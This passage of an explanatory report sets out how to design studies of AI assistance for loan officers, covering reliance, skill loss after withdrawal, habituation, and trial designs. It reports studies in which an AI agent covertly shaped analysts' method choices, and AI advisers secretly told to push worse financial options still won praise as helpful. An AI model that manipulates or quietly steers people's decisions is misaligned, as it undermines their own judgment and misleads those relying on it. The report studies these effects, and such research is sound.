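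That experiment also had the lowest refusal rate among people without the AI, at 17%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking people how confident they were had encouraged them to guess, so they dropped the question from later experiments. If the bank wants to measure confidence, it should ask every officer in the same way and accept that asking may change how they decide.

When participants can decline to answer, a study can measure accuracy per question or per answer given. In the fourth experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, and they saw a reminder of this rule before every question. Among people without the AI, these payments raised refusals from 32% to 41%. The share of questions they got right was about the same with the payments (27%) as without them (28%), but the share of their answers that were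 right rose from about 41% to 46%. Only accuracy per answer reflects the mistakes people avoided by declining.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose an officer can pass a file to a senior colleague instead of deciding it herself.

| Per 100 applications | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | 70 | 95 |
| Right | 56 | 70 |
| Wrong | 14 | 25 |
| Right, per application | 56% | 70% |
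| Right, per decision made | 80% | 74% |

With the AI, she makes 14 more correct decisions and 11 more wrong ones. This leaves the bank slightly better off if a wrong decision does as much harm as a right one does good and passing on a file does neither, but worse off if a wrong decision does twice as much harm. The bank should report all three counts (right, wrong and passed on) and set their relative weights in advance. Under the 10-cent rule, Marcoccia and colleagues' participants lost about half a cent per question without the AI and 6 cents with it, so in that study the advice did harm by any of these measures.

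The experiments can't show whether AI lowers decision quality in ordinary use, because the advice was wrong by design. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people also stop declining to answer when the advice is usually right, in which case answering more often could be good. The size of the effect also depends on the stakes. In the experiment with reminders before every question, payment cut requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised correct answers among people with the AI from 11% to 16%. A loan officer whose bonus depends on her loans may therefore rely on the AI less than a volunteer with nothing at stake.

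### When no answer is correct

Some professional decisions have several defensible answers, so researchers can't measure an error rate, but they can still measure how much AI influences the decisions. In a trial published in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Anthropic ran the study, and all the analysts worked with its AI agent, Claude Code.

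Each analyst had to make four choices about method and then recommend expanding or ending the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, such as measuring productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. For each choice, a coin flip secretly decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue honestly. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that it was also told to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option.

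On the four choices about method, analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, this figure would be 50%, because a coin flip determined which option it favoured. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% versus 14%). Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

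The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain, at 17 points (p = 0.069). But the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis needs repeating, but it suggests that much of the agent's influence came through choices of method made before anyone discussed the recommendation. A study that randomized only the final advice would have missed this influence.

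None of this shows that the analysts decided worse. Both options were defensible, and the agent pushed whichever one the coin flip selected, so even if one was better, the agent steered people towards it about as often as away from it. Showing harm requires an independent standard of decision quality. The trial included one possible standard by testing whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate of its benefit. The result was 23 points in that direction, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.110).

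Some evidence suggests that the agent improved the work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The study randomly assigned what the agent favoured, but not who had an agent, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the analysts in the two groups. Still, an agent could plausibly prevent coding mistakes while also making most of the judgment calls.

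An AI model's influence can matter even when it makes no single decision worse. If every analyst uses the same model and it always favours the same option, they will agree for that reason alone. Anyone who treats their agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident.

The bank could use this design to track reliance over the year. It would need old files on which a panel working without AI considers both approval and refusal reasonable. In January and again in December, a coin flip would decide what the AI recommends on each file. If officers followed the recommendation 60% of the time in January and 85% in December, their reliance would have grown, and the bank could see this without waiting for loans to mature. The bank would still need outcomes to learn whether the extra reliance was a mistake.

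### What people report and how they work

Asking officers whether the AI helps them is easy, but people are poor judges of this. In the Anthropic trial, 77% of analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately but often left out where those decisions had come from.

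People can also approve of advice that harms them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Two of the three advisers were secretly instructed to promote a worse option. In the financial scenarios they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points, yet 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called them helpful. Experience may not prevent people from misjudging what influences them. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents as much as students, though the agents largely denied the influence that the students admitted. Software developers have likewise believed that AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

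The bank could instead record how long officers spend on a file, whether they open the applicant's documents before reading the recommendation, and how often they overrule it. These process measures are available immediately and cover refused loans too. They can also help explain a habituation effect, since officers who stop opening the documents are probably relying on the AI more.

The same behaviour can reflect good or bad judgment. For example, people may spend a long time on a file because they are careful or because they are confused, and they may decide quickly out of skill or neglect. Output is an especially risky measure. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions.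 The experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's work, so a manager who counted completed tasks would have ranked some of the most careful people too low.

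## Testing people after the AI is taken away

When a loan officer always works with an AI, the bank can't see how well she would decide alone. A withdrawal test measures this by having her judge some applications without the AI. A low score can mean that she has lost skill, that she learned less than she would have by working alone, or only that she resented losing a tool she had just been using. Most experiments so far can't fully separate these explanations, because they test people within minutes of removing the AI and use only one comparison group.

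### The test step by step

Trattner proposes a protocol for people who use AI to check factual claims that is easy to adapt to loan decisions. To get a baseline, the bank has all 60 officers judge a set of old files on their own in December, before it introduces the AI. Judging these files is practice, so officers who will never get the AI have to do it too. From January, a randomly chosen half of the officers work with the AI.

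The following December, the bank removes the AI for the test. Trattner advises against withholding it from real, high-stakes decisions where people would normally be entitled to use it, so the officers again judge old files. The bank also has to make sure the officers don't use AI anyway. In the first trial run of a programming experiment for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the second, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

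The main test should take place some time after the officers last use the AI. Trattner suggests 7 to 14 days, with later tests as well if the tool is for long-term professional use. The test also needs new cases, since an officer may remember a file they have seen before. The December files must be as hard as the baseline files, or a change in difficulty will look like a change in skill. The bank can deal with this by making two sets of files and giving half the officers set A first and the other half set B first.

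The delay is harder to arrange in a bank than in a laboratory, where people go home and forget about the task. If an officer who decides 20 applications a week keeps the AI until the test, there is no delay. If she works without it for two weeks, she practises on 40 applications and may recover some of her skill. The bank could instead test each officer on her first morning back from a two-week holiday, which gives users and non-users the same break.

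### What to compare

Trattner's protocol separates the tool-removal cost from the effect of past AI use on later performance without the AI. The tool-removal cost is the gap between constant users and officers who have just lost the AI. Trattner calls the other quantity the epistemic transfer effect, though "delayed transfer effect" is a plainer name.

```
Delayed transfer effect = score without the AI, after a period of using it
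                        − score without the AI, after a comparison activity

Tool-removal cost       = score with the AI switched on
                        − score with the AI switched off
                          (both after a period of using it)
```

All these scores are group averages. The delayed transfer effect compares groups with different histories of AI use under the same test conditions. The tool-removal cost compares performance with and without the AI among people with the same history, so it mostly reflects how useful the AI is. It is high for a very good AI even if users have lost no skill.

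To measure how much accuracy falls when the AI is taken away, researchers should randomly choose which files come with the AI. In one of Trattner's studies, people practised with an AI that gave its verdict first, then judged four claims with its help and four more without it. Their accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2%, but tiredness may account for part of the drop because the unassisted claims always came last.

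The delayed transfer effect depends on what the comparison group does. Trattner recommends two comparison groups, one that practises the same task without AI and one that spends the time on something unrelated. In Trattner's invented example, people later get 70% right after practising with the AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. The AI's effect is then 0 points compared with the first group and +10 points compared with the second. The AI users learned something, but no more than they would have by practising without it.

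At the bank, the natural comparison is with officers who practise without the AI, since officers must decide applications whether or not they have it. With this comparison, the delayed transfer effect is the skilling effect measured after a pause. A group with no practice is harder to find, but the bank could test officers who spent the year on secondment in another department, ideally having been chosen for secondment at random.

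### Three explanations for a low score

Suppose all officers got 70% of files right at baseline and every later test is equally hard. These invented figures show how they might score without the AI a year later.

| | Just after removal | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Practised without the AI | 74% | 74% |
| Did not practise | 70% | 70% |
| Used the AI and lost skill | 66% | 66% |
| Used the AI and learned less | 71% | 71% |
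| Used the AI and felt frustrated without it | 66% | 74% |

An immediate test can't distinguish lost skill from frustration, because both give 66%. A delayed test can, provided the frustration has passed by then. Comparing AI users only with officers who practised alone can't distinguish lost skill from reduced learning, so it helps to include officers who didn't practise. AI users who score below the officers who didn't practise have probably lost more skill than they would have by not doing the job at all, while those who score between the two groups have learned something, but less than they could have by practising alone.

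A baseline shows whether officers have got worse. But skills fade anyway without use, and only the group without practice shows how much. The explanations can also combine, since an officer may have learned a little less and be annoyed too.

### Experiments that test people at once

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in total. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and some had a chatbot that was preloaded with each problem and would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and all participants were given three more problems to do alone.

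| | Solved, after AI use | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI use | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The analysis left out anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this filter by copying its answers. The filter kept 185 of 191 people with the AI and only 120 of 163 without it, so more weak solvers probably remained among the AI users. The second experiment filtered people by a test they took before anyone had the AI. It also gave the comparison group a help panel that disappeared when the chatbot did, so both groups lost help. The gap shrank to 6 points, but it is unclear which of the two changes was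 responsible.

Frustration may explain part of the remaining gap. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so someone annoyed at losing the chatbot had little reason to persist. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for those who hadn't. If the AI users had skipped as rarely as the others and kept that success rate, the gap would have been about 4 points instead of 6. Those 4 points could reflect less practice or less effort. One of the three final problems was also an exact repeat from the practice phase, which favoured people who had worked it out for themselves.

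These experiments are weak evidence of lost skill. Liu and colleagues report that among people who had asked the chatbot for direct answers, the share of problems solved fell by 11 percentage points from the pretest to the final test, but the final test was also harder. The pretest contained only one-step problems, while two of the three final problems needed more steps. The comparison group's score held steady on this harder test, which suggests that its members had improved with practice and the AI users had not. A retest a week later, with payment for correct answers, would show whether that difference lasts.

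Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment gives a clearer case of reduced learning. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with it, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions. The AI group didn't finish the exercises significantly faster. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 standard deviations).

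The developers with AI must have either learned less or tried less hard on the quiz, since they had never used the library before and had no skill with it to lose. Learning less seems more likely, because the typical developer without AI had to fix three errors during the exercises, compared with one for the typical AI user, and the largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding faults in code. But the quiz came straight after the exercises, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last or whether a few days of ordinary work with Trio would close it.

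The design of the school experiment mentioned at the start of this report helps to rule out frustration. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 pupils in Turkish high-school maths classes. Some practised with an unrestricted chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. Pupils with the unrestricted chatbot solved more practice problems than those without AI but did worse in a later exam that they took alone. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) give the exam loss as 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about the 42nd percentile.

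According to Trattner, the version with hints largely avoided this harm. Its users also lost an AI when the exam began, so the loss of a tool can't easily explain why only the other group did worse. The unrestricted chatbot probably did the pupils' practice for them, which would again be reduced learning, although losing a chatbot that gives answers may also be more annoying than losing one that gives hints. Comparing the pupils who used the unrestricted chatbot with a group that didn't practise at all would show whether they had learned anything.

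### Logic puzzles with different kinds of help

In the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier, in which people could exchange points for hints, every group improved between the first and last phases. In the last phase, people who had been able to get hints for few points were about as accurate as everyone else, but they took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had AI. Because every group had improved, the slower times also suggest reduced learning. A loan study that scored only accuracy would miss a difference like this.

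Wu and colleagues also report that people who asked for hints performed worse afterwards than people who didn't. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, because the people who never asked for a hint (33 of the 82 with access, by the study's counts) may have been better at puzzles to begin with.

In a related experiment with 132 people, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, varied how much each hint revealed. One version of the AI gave the position of one object out of six, and the other gave three. People who had used the three-position version performed about as well afterwards as people who never had AI, while those who had used the one-position version did somewhat worse (p = 0.08). This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI harms learning by doing people's work for them. Perhaps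 a single position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. The result could also be chance, and the experiment would have to be repeated before anyone designed a tool around it.

### What remains a week later

Contractor and Reyes ran one of the few experiments with a delayed test. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned which students could use AI. The students took a test on their own immediately afterwards, and 204 of them returned about a week later for another test with new questions.

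Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56.3%, and 5.1 points higher on the second, where the others averaged 49.5%. More students in the AI group cheated on the first test, which may have inflated that result, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of the gain. The comparison group had studied the same material for the same time, so this is a positive delayed transfer effect against active practice, the more demanding comparison.

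These students learned more with AI while Shen and Tamkin's developers learned less, possibly because the two groups were trying to do different things. Both experiments supplied GPT-4o, so the model isn't the obvious reason. The developers received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. The students knew they would have to show what they had learned, and each correct answer earned them a lottery ticket. With AI, the students spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. If this explanation is right, a bank that rewards officers for the number of files they clear should expect them to learn less from the AI than a bank that rewards good decisions. Nobody has tested this directly, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

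In both experiments, how well people did afterward also varied with how they had used the AI. Developers who asked it for explanations or only about concepts averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, while those who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged between 24% and 39%. Among the students, those who had used AI to explain ideas kept more of their gains than those who had it write for them. But people chose these approaches themselves, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, and more motivated people may both ask for explanations and learn more. The developers' averages also come from groups of two to seven people. The Turkish experiment is more convincing on this point because it randomly assigned pupils to a chatbot with or without restrictions.

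Contractor and Reyes average their own results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments and find that AI raises learning by 0.18 standard deviations. Many of the tools in that average were designed to teach, so it is weak evidence about an AI that only recommends approval or refusal. It does show that worse performance after removal is not the usual result.

### Four weeks of judging news

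Most of these experiments gave people only one session with the AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items (a headline with a picture) were real or fake. In each session, people first judged some items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and finally judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by 21% on average while people were using it, but accuracy on the new items they judged alone was 15.3% lower in week 4 than in week 0.

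Another result from the same study counts against interpreting this decline as lost skill. Accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot appeared, did not change significantly over the four weeks, though people who had lost the ability to spot fake news should have done worse then too. The decline appeared only just after people had used the chatbot, so tiredness, boredom or a growing reluctance to think without it would explain the result at least as well as lost skill. Each person also judged only four new items at the end of a session, so one extra mistake lowered that person's score by 25 points.

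The study also had no group without AI, so nobody knows whether people who judged news alone for a month would have declined as well. They might have been just as bored by week 4. A comparison group that argued about the items with another person, or judged more of them, would help answer this. So would a test on a day with no chatbot session.

### When a study finds no loss

In some experiments, researchers detected no harm after the AI was removed. Trattner describes one by Karny and colleagues (2024), in which people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. The AI helped while it was available, and afterwards the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another, by Fan and colleagues (2025), with 117 participants. ChatGPT improved the essays of those who used it but made no detectable difference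 to what they learned.

A study that detects no loss has not shown that there is none. If the bank's 95% confidence interval for the delayed transfer effect runs from −5 to +3 points, the AI may still have left its users 5 points worse off. Trattner recommends deciding beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, say 2 points either way. The bank can then conclude that AI users and non-users are practically equal only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2. This check usually uses a 90% interval, which is slightly narrower.

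This standard is hard to meet. In Trattner's own study, 474 people came back after about eight days and judged 16 new claims each, but that was too little data to establish that users of two versions of an AI assistant scored within 5 points of each other.

### Does unassisted skill matter if the AI is always there?

Trattner thinks retained skill matters most when people use the tool repeatedly on a task they could learn to do better, are likely to face similar cases without it, and can cause serious harm by getting them wrong. A manager might object that her officers will continue to have the AI, so their performance without it is irrelevant. Trattner partly agrees, noting that a calculator can be valuable without teaching anyone arithmetic.

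Outages alone rarely justify much concern, although they are the usual reason given for testing people without the AI. At the first bank in the earlier example, constant users of the AI do 4 points better than officers who never had it, and 4 points worse when it is down. If the AI is unavailable for 1% of decisions, the average benefit falls from 4 points to 3.92. The officers would be worse off overall only if the AI were unavailable for more than half of all decisions. Outages matter more where a few bad hours can do lasting damage, as in a hospital.

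A stronger reply is that the AI makes mistakes and officers have to catch them. Shen and Tamkin worry about their result for this reason, because the developers who used AI were weakest at finding faults, the skill they would need to check AI-written code. But the manager can answer that if officers at the first bank have become worse at catching the AI's mistakes, their 74% already includes the mistakes they missed, and it is still better than 70%.

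Her answer holds only while the AI keeps making the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate. If the supplier replaces the model, or a recession makes borrowers default for reasons that were rare in the AI's training data, the AI may be wrong more often and in unfamiliar ways. Last year's assisted performance is then a poor guide to how well officers will cope, because they will have to rely more on their own skill, and the bank can't tell how much of that skill remains by measuring their performance with the AI in good times.

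Even so, judging a file alone is a somewhat different skill from noticing that a recommendation is wrong. An officer could be good at the first and still accept whatever the AI recommends. The bank can test the second skill directly by leaving the AI on and planting wrong recommendations in some of the old files. Trattner suggests varying whether the advice is correct independently of how hard the case is, and reporting separately how people respond to good and bad advice. Both results are needed because an officer who overrules every recommendation will catch all the planted errors but also reject all the good advice.

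The bank needs some officers who are skilled without the AI in any case, because the reference answers have to come from a panel that works without it. If every senior officer depends on the AI, nobody at the bank will be able to judge whether it is right.

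## Novelty, habituation and the length of a study

A withdrawal test measures what officers can do on one date, and the result might differ on another. In the earlier example, the AI added 10 points in January and only 4 in December. If the bank had stopped its study in January, it would have expected more than twice the benefit it had by the end of the year. A longer study reveals the drop but not its cause. A drop caused by fading enthusiasm has probably ended by the summer, while one caused by growing carelessness may continue into the next year.

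### Different causes of the same drop

In each row of this invented table, a single cause changes the AI's effect over the year. The last column gives the AI's effect in December on officers using it for the first time.

| What changes | January | March | June | December | First-time users in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm for a new tool fades | +10 | +5 | +4 | +4 | +10 |
| Officers rely on the AI too much | +10 | +9 | +7 | +4 | +10 |
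| Officers tire of its recommendations | +10 | +8 | +6 | +4 | +10 |
| AI users stop feeling watched | +10 | +6 | +4 | +4 | +10 |
| A new lending rule arrives in May | +10 | +10 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Officers learn to use the tool | +4 | +7 | +9 | +10 | +4 |

Five of the six rows run from 10 points to 4, so the bank can't tell them apart by comparing January with December. Monthly results help a little, since a new rule should change the effect suddenly. But with 60 officers, the estimate for any one month has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it is hard to tell an effect of 5 points in March from one of 8. Causes can also cancel out, so if officers learn to use the tool while growing careless with it, the effect may look constant all year.

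A novelty effect is a response to the AI that arises because the AI is new. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a desire to use new technology that tends to diminish over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 specialists in online experiments, most of whom agree that such effects are common. In one example, a new badge feature at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% later.

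People may also take more care for a while when they know someone is recording their work. If the AI logs every click and the other officers work unrecorded, only the AI users will make this extra effort, and the AI will seem to help more in January than it really does. If the bank records both groups, the AI can seem to help less at first, because officers without it make fewer mistakes than usual and so leave fewer for it to prevent. Its effect then seems to grow as they relax. The bank can reduce both problems by recording everyone in the same way from October, so that officers are used to it before the AI arrives.

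The lending rule in the table settles many hard applications automatically, which leaves less for the AI to add. The rule is unrelated to how officers use the AI.

More reliance on the AI doesn't always lower its benefit. Wang and Baiocchi model three ways in which repeated use might change behaviour, and their equations imply these effects on accuracy for constant users:

```
Growing over-reliance:              (2μ − 1) × (a + b·e)
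Growing alert fatigue:              (2μ − 1) × (a − b·(1 − μ)·e)
Learning when to trust the AI:      (2μ − 1) × a + b·e
```

Here μ is the share of recommendations that are right, a is how much more often people choose the recommended option when they first see it, and b is the strength of the later change. Accumulated exposure, e, rises from 0 on first use towards 1. If the AI is right 75% of the time and a and b are both 0.2, all three effects start at 10 points. With long use, alert fatigue lowers the effect to 7.5 points, over-reliance raises it to 20, and learning when to trust the AI raises it to 30.

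This happens because people in the over-reliance model accept right and wrong recommendations equally often, so copying a fairly accurate AI can only help them. Real loan officers know things the AI doesn't, and over-reliance harms them when they abandon decisions they would have got right. Still, the model shows that a rising effect can hide growing over-reliance, which the bank might discover only when the AI got worse. In the fatigue model, people trust the AI less each time they see it make a mistake, but a real loan officer may wait years to see one.

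### Comparing people on the same day

Google had a similar problem measuring whether people who see more adverts on its search page learn to ignore them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found it "basically impossible" to isolate this learning by adjusting for everything else that had changed during an experiment. Seasons and software updates also alter the direct effect of showing more adverts, and even a small change in that effect can be larger than the learning.

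They solved this with a post-period, in which both groups see the same adverts after one has seen extra adverts for several months and the other has seen the usual number. If the groups were alike to begin with and the group that saw extra adverts now clicks less than the other, the difference must come from what they saw earlier. The researchers check that the groups were alike by also treating them identically for a period before the experiment.

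In December, the bank could either give the AI to every officer or take it away from every officer. If everyone has it, the gap in decision quality between officers who have used it all along and those using it for the first time is the habituation effect. If no one has it, the gap between former users and officers who never had it is the skilling effect. Both groups work under the same rules in the same month, so a change in lending policy can't be mistaken for a change in the officers.

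A delayed start can therefore show whether the new lending rule caused the drop, because in that case the table has first-time users gaining only 4 points in December, the same as constant users. It can't separate the other four causes, which all leave first-time users with a gain of 10. To tell those apart, the bank needs to look at officers' behaviour. Their agreement with the AI should rise if they are relying on it too much and fall if they are tired of it.

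A post-period gives no results until the end of the study, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a second experiment. Each day, they showed the extra adverts to a new random sample from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the usual number. They compared these one-day users with the long-exposed group to follow users' learning as it happened. The results contributed to Google's decision to show about half as many adverts on its mobile pages.

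The bank has too few people to copy this. If two of its 30 comparison officers tried the AI for the first time each month, 22 would have tried it by the end of November, leaving only eight never-users. Each month's estimate of the habituation effect would also be based on just two first-time users, with a standard error of about 4.4 points.

### The stepped double wedge

In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, which many hospitals already know, groups start a treatment one after another. Wang and Baiocchi's double wedge adds groups that begin with the AI and lose it one after another, along with people who always or never have it. They also derive a formula for the group sizes that keeps the total error across the four effects as small as possible in the worst case. For 20 people over five periods, it gives roughly this plan, where 1 means that a person has the AI:

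| History | People | Period 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop in period 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop in period 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop in period 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop in period 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start in period 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start in period 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start in period 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
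| Start in period 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each effect comes from comparing cells in the same column. In period 4, people who will stop using the AI in period 5 still count as constant users because they have had it all along, and people who will start in period 5 still count as never-users. This gives five of each.

| Effect in period 4 | Average of these people | Minus the average of these |
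|---|---|---|
| Global | 5 constant users | 5 never-users |
| Immediate | 2 who start in period 4 | 5 never-users |
| Habituation | 5 constant users | 2 who start in period 4 |
| Skilling | 2 who stop in period 4 | 5 never-users |

The remaining six people switched earlier, so they aren't in any of these comparisons. By period 5 that number has risen to ten, and only six of the 20 people still help to estimate the global effect.

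This makes the design's estimates imprecise for a small bank. If the bank tripled the plan to use all 60 officers, it would have nine constant users and nine never-users in the last period. The standard error of the global effect would be 2.8 points, compared with about 1.5 in an ordinary trial with 30 officers in each group. The standard error of the habituation and skilling effects would be about 3.2 points, nearly as large as the 4-point effects the bank is trying to detect.

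Four groups of 15 officers, with all the switches in December, would reduce that to 2.2 points, but would measure habituation and skilling only in December. The double wedge is more useful if the bank wants to know when these effects set in. Even then, it should use few periods, because monthly switches create 24 different histories, with only two or three officers for each, while quarterly switches create eight.

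Wang and Baiocchi also compare their design with flipping a coin for every decision, which gives a biased estimate of the global effect when past use of the AI matters. In their simulations of growing over-reliance, the double wedge had a larger typical error than the coin flips in small trials. It became the better choice at about 175 people when past use had a strong influence and at about 3,700 when the influence was weak. A bank with 60 officers would need the double wedge mainly to estimate the other three effects, which the coin flips can't do without further assumptions.

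### How many months

In Google's experiments, people's response to adverts changed quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along exponential curves. The half-life of such a curve is the time it takes for half of the total change to happen. If habituation at the bank has a half-life of one month, a three-month study will capture 88% of it. If the half-life is six months, a three-month study will capture only 29%, and a one-year study 75%.

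Sigerson and colleagues report that the effect of content-ranking changes on the number of daily social media users has a half-life of around a month. Other effects take longer to develop. On Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. It is unclear which pattern the effects of AI assistance follow. Enthusiasm may fade within weeks, but skills that took years to build could take much longer to fade. In one field study, students' exam losses grew over two years.

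Most trials of AI assistance are too short to show novelty effects or habituation. In the 274 trials Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median number of decision-makers was 89, and the median number of decisions per person was 28, which a loan officer makes in a week and a half. Only 51 of the trials looked for either effect, and only two used a stepped wedge.

The bank could run its study until the effect stops changing. It would have to define "stops changing" in advance, because otherwise it might end the study after a lucky month.

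### When the AI changes during the study

A supplier can replace its model within a year, perhaps more than once. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) call this intervention drift in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*. Even if a trial's results are accurate for the version tested, schools may learn little from them about the version they now have.

The bank could freeze the AI's version for the year. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this, because a mid-study update makes it unclear what caused the result. With the version fixed, any change in the AI's effect must come from the officers, the applicants or the rules.

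If the supplier has released a new model by December, some of the old results may still apply to it. In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose reusing data on patients whom both the old and new models flag as high-risk, and recruiting mostly patients whom only the new model flags. In simulated trials of breast cancer screening, this cut the number of new patients by 46.6%. The reduction depends on how often both models flag the same patients. Across six pairs of real models, the older one flagged between 2.5% and 64.8% of the patients in the newer one's top-risk group.

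This approach assumes that doctors respond to a recommendation in the same way whichever model made it. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) allows for people trusting a more accurate model more. It uses an old trial to calculate upper and lower limits on a new model's effect, assuming that the same recommendation never does more harm when it comes from a more accurate model. That assumption is doubtful when the recommendation is wrong, since officers who trust the AI more will probably follow more of its mistakes. Chen and Oberst suggest including at least two models of different accuracy in the original trial, which would give researchers a chance to detect this. But even a good estimate of the new model's immediate effect wouldn't show how a year with it would change officers.

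Alternatively, the bank could study access to whichever version is current. This is closer to what it would buy, but changes in the AI's effect over time are harder to interpret. If updates add 4 points during the year and habituation removes 4, the AI's effect will look constant. A delayed-start group helps with this too. In December, first-time and constant users both have the latest version, so the gap between them reflects their different histories rather than the updates. This comparison requires everyone with the AI to receive each update on the same day. The result is also specific to this series of models, and officers may adapt differently to next year's.

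Harrison and colleagues favour short randomized trials that researchers repeat as the product changes. Their example is a four-week trial of Medly, an AI tutor, in English secondary schools. Pupils who revised with Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on a science test than pupils who revised in their own way. Harrison and colleagues call this finding preliminary, partly because 31% of the 929 pupils didn't take the final test. Repeating the trial with each major version would show whether the benefit persists across versions. However, repeated four-week trials with new pupils can't show how a year of use affects a pupil.

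Re-randomizing the same people at every release leaves few who have the AI throughout or never have it, and those are the groups that matter most. Suppose the bank flips a coin for each officer at each of three releases to decide who has the AI until the next one. Only about one officer in eight will have it throughout, and one in eight will never have it, which leaves seven or eight officers in each group. It would be better to keep one group without the AI for the whole study and randomize only which of the AI users get the new version.

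For a bank deciding whether to buy, the best of these options is probably to study access to the current version, with updates on fixed dates and a delayed-start group. Freezing the version makes more sense for researchers who want to understand habituation itself.

### Predicting December from February

The bank may not want to wait a year. It could instead use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a later one, as tumour size sometimes stands in for survival in cancer trials. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. They use older data to estimate how the early measures predict the late outcome, then calculate a prediction for everyone in a new experiment and compare the groups' predicted outcomes.

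Suppose that in the bank's old records, each extra point of accuracy in February predicts 0.8 more points in December, and each extra minute spent on a file predicts 0.5 more. In the new experiment, the AI raises February accuracy by 8 points and cuts the time per file by 4 minutes. The surrogate index predicts a December effect of 0.8 × 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 4.4 points.

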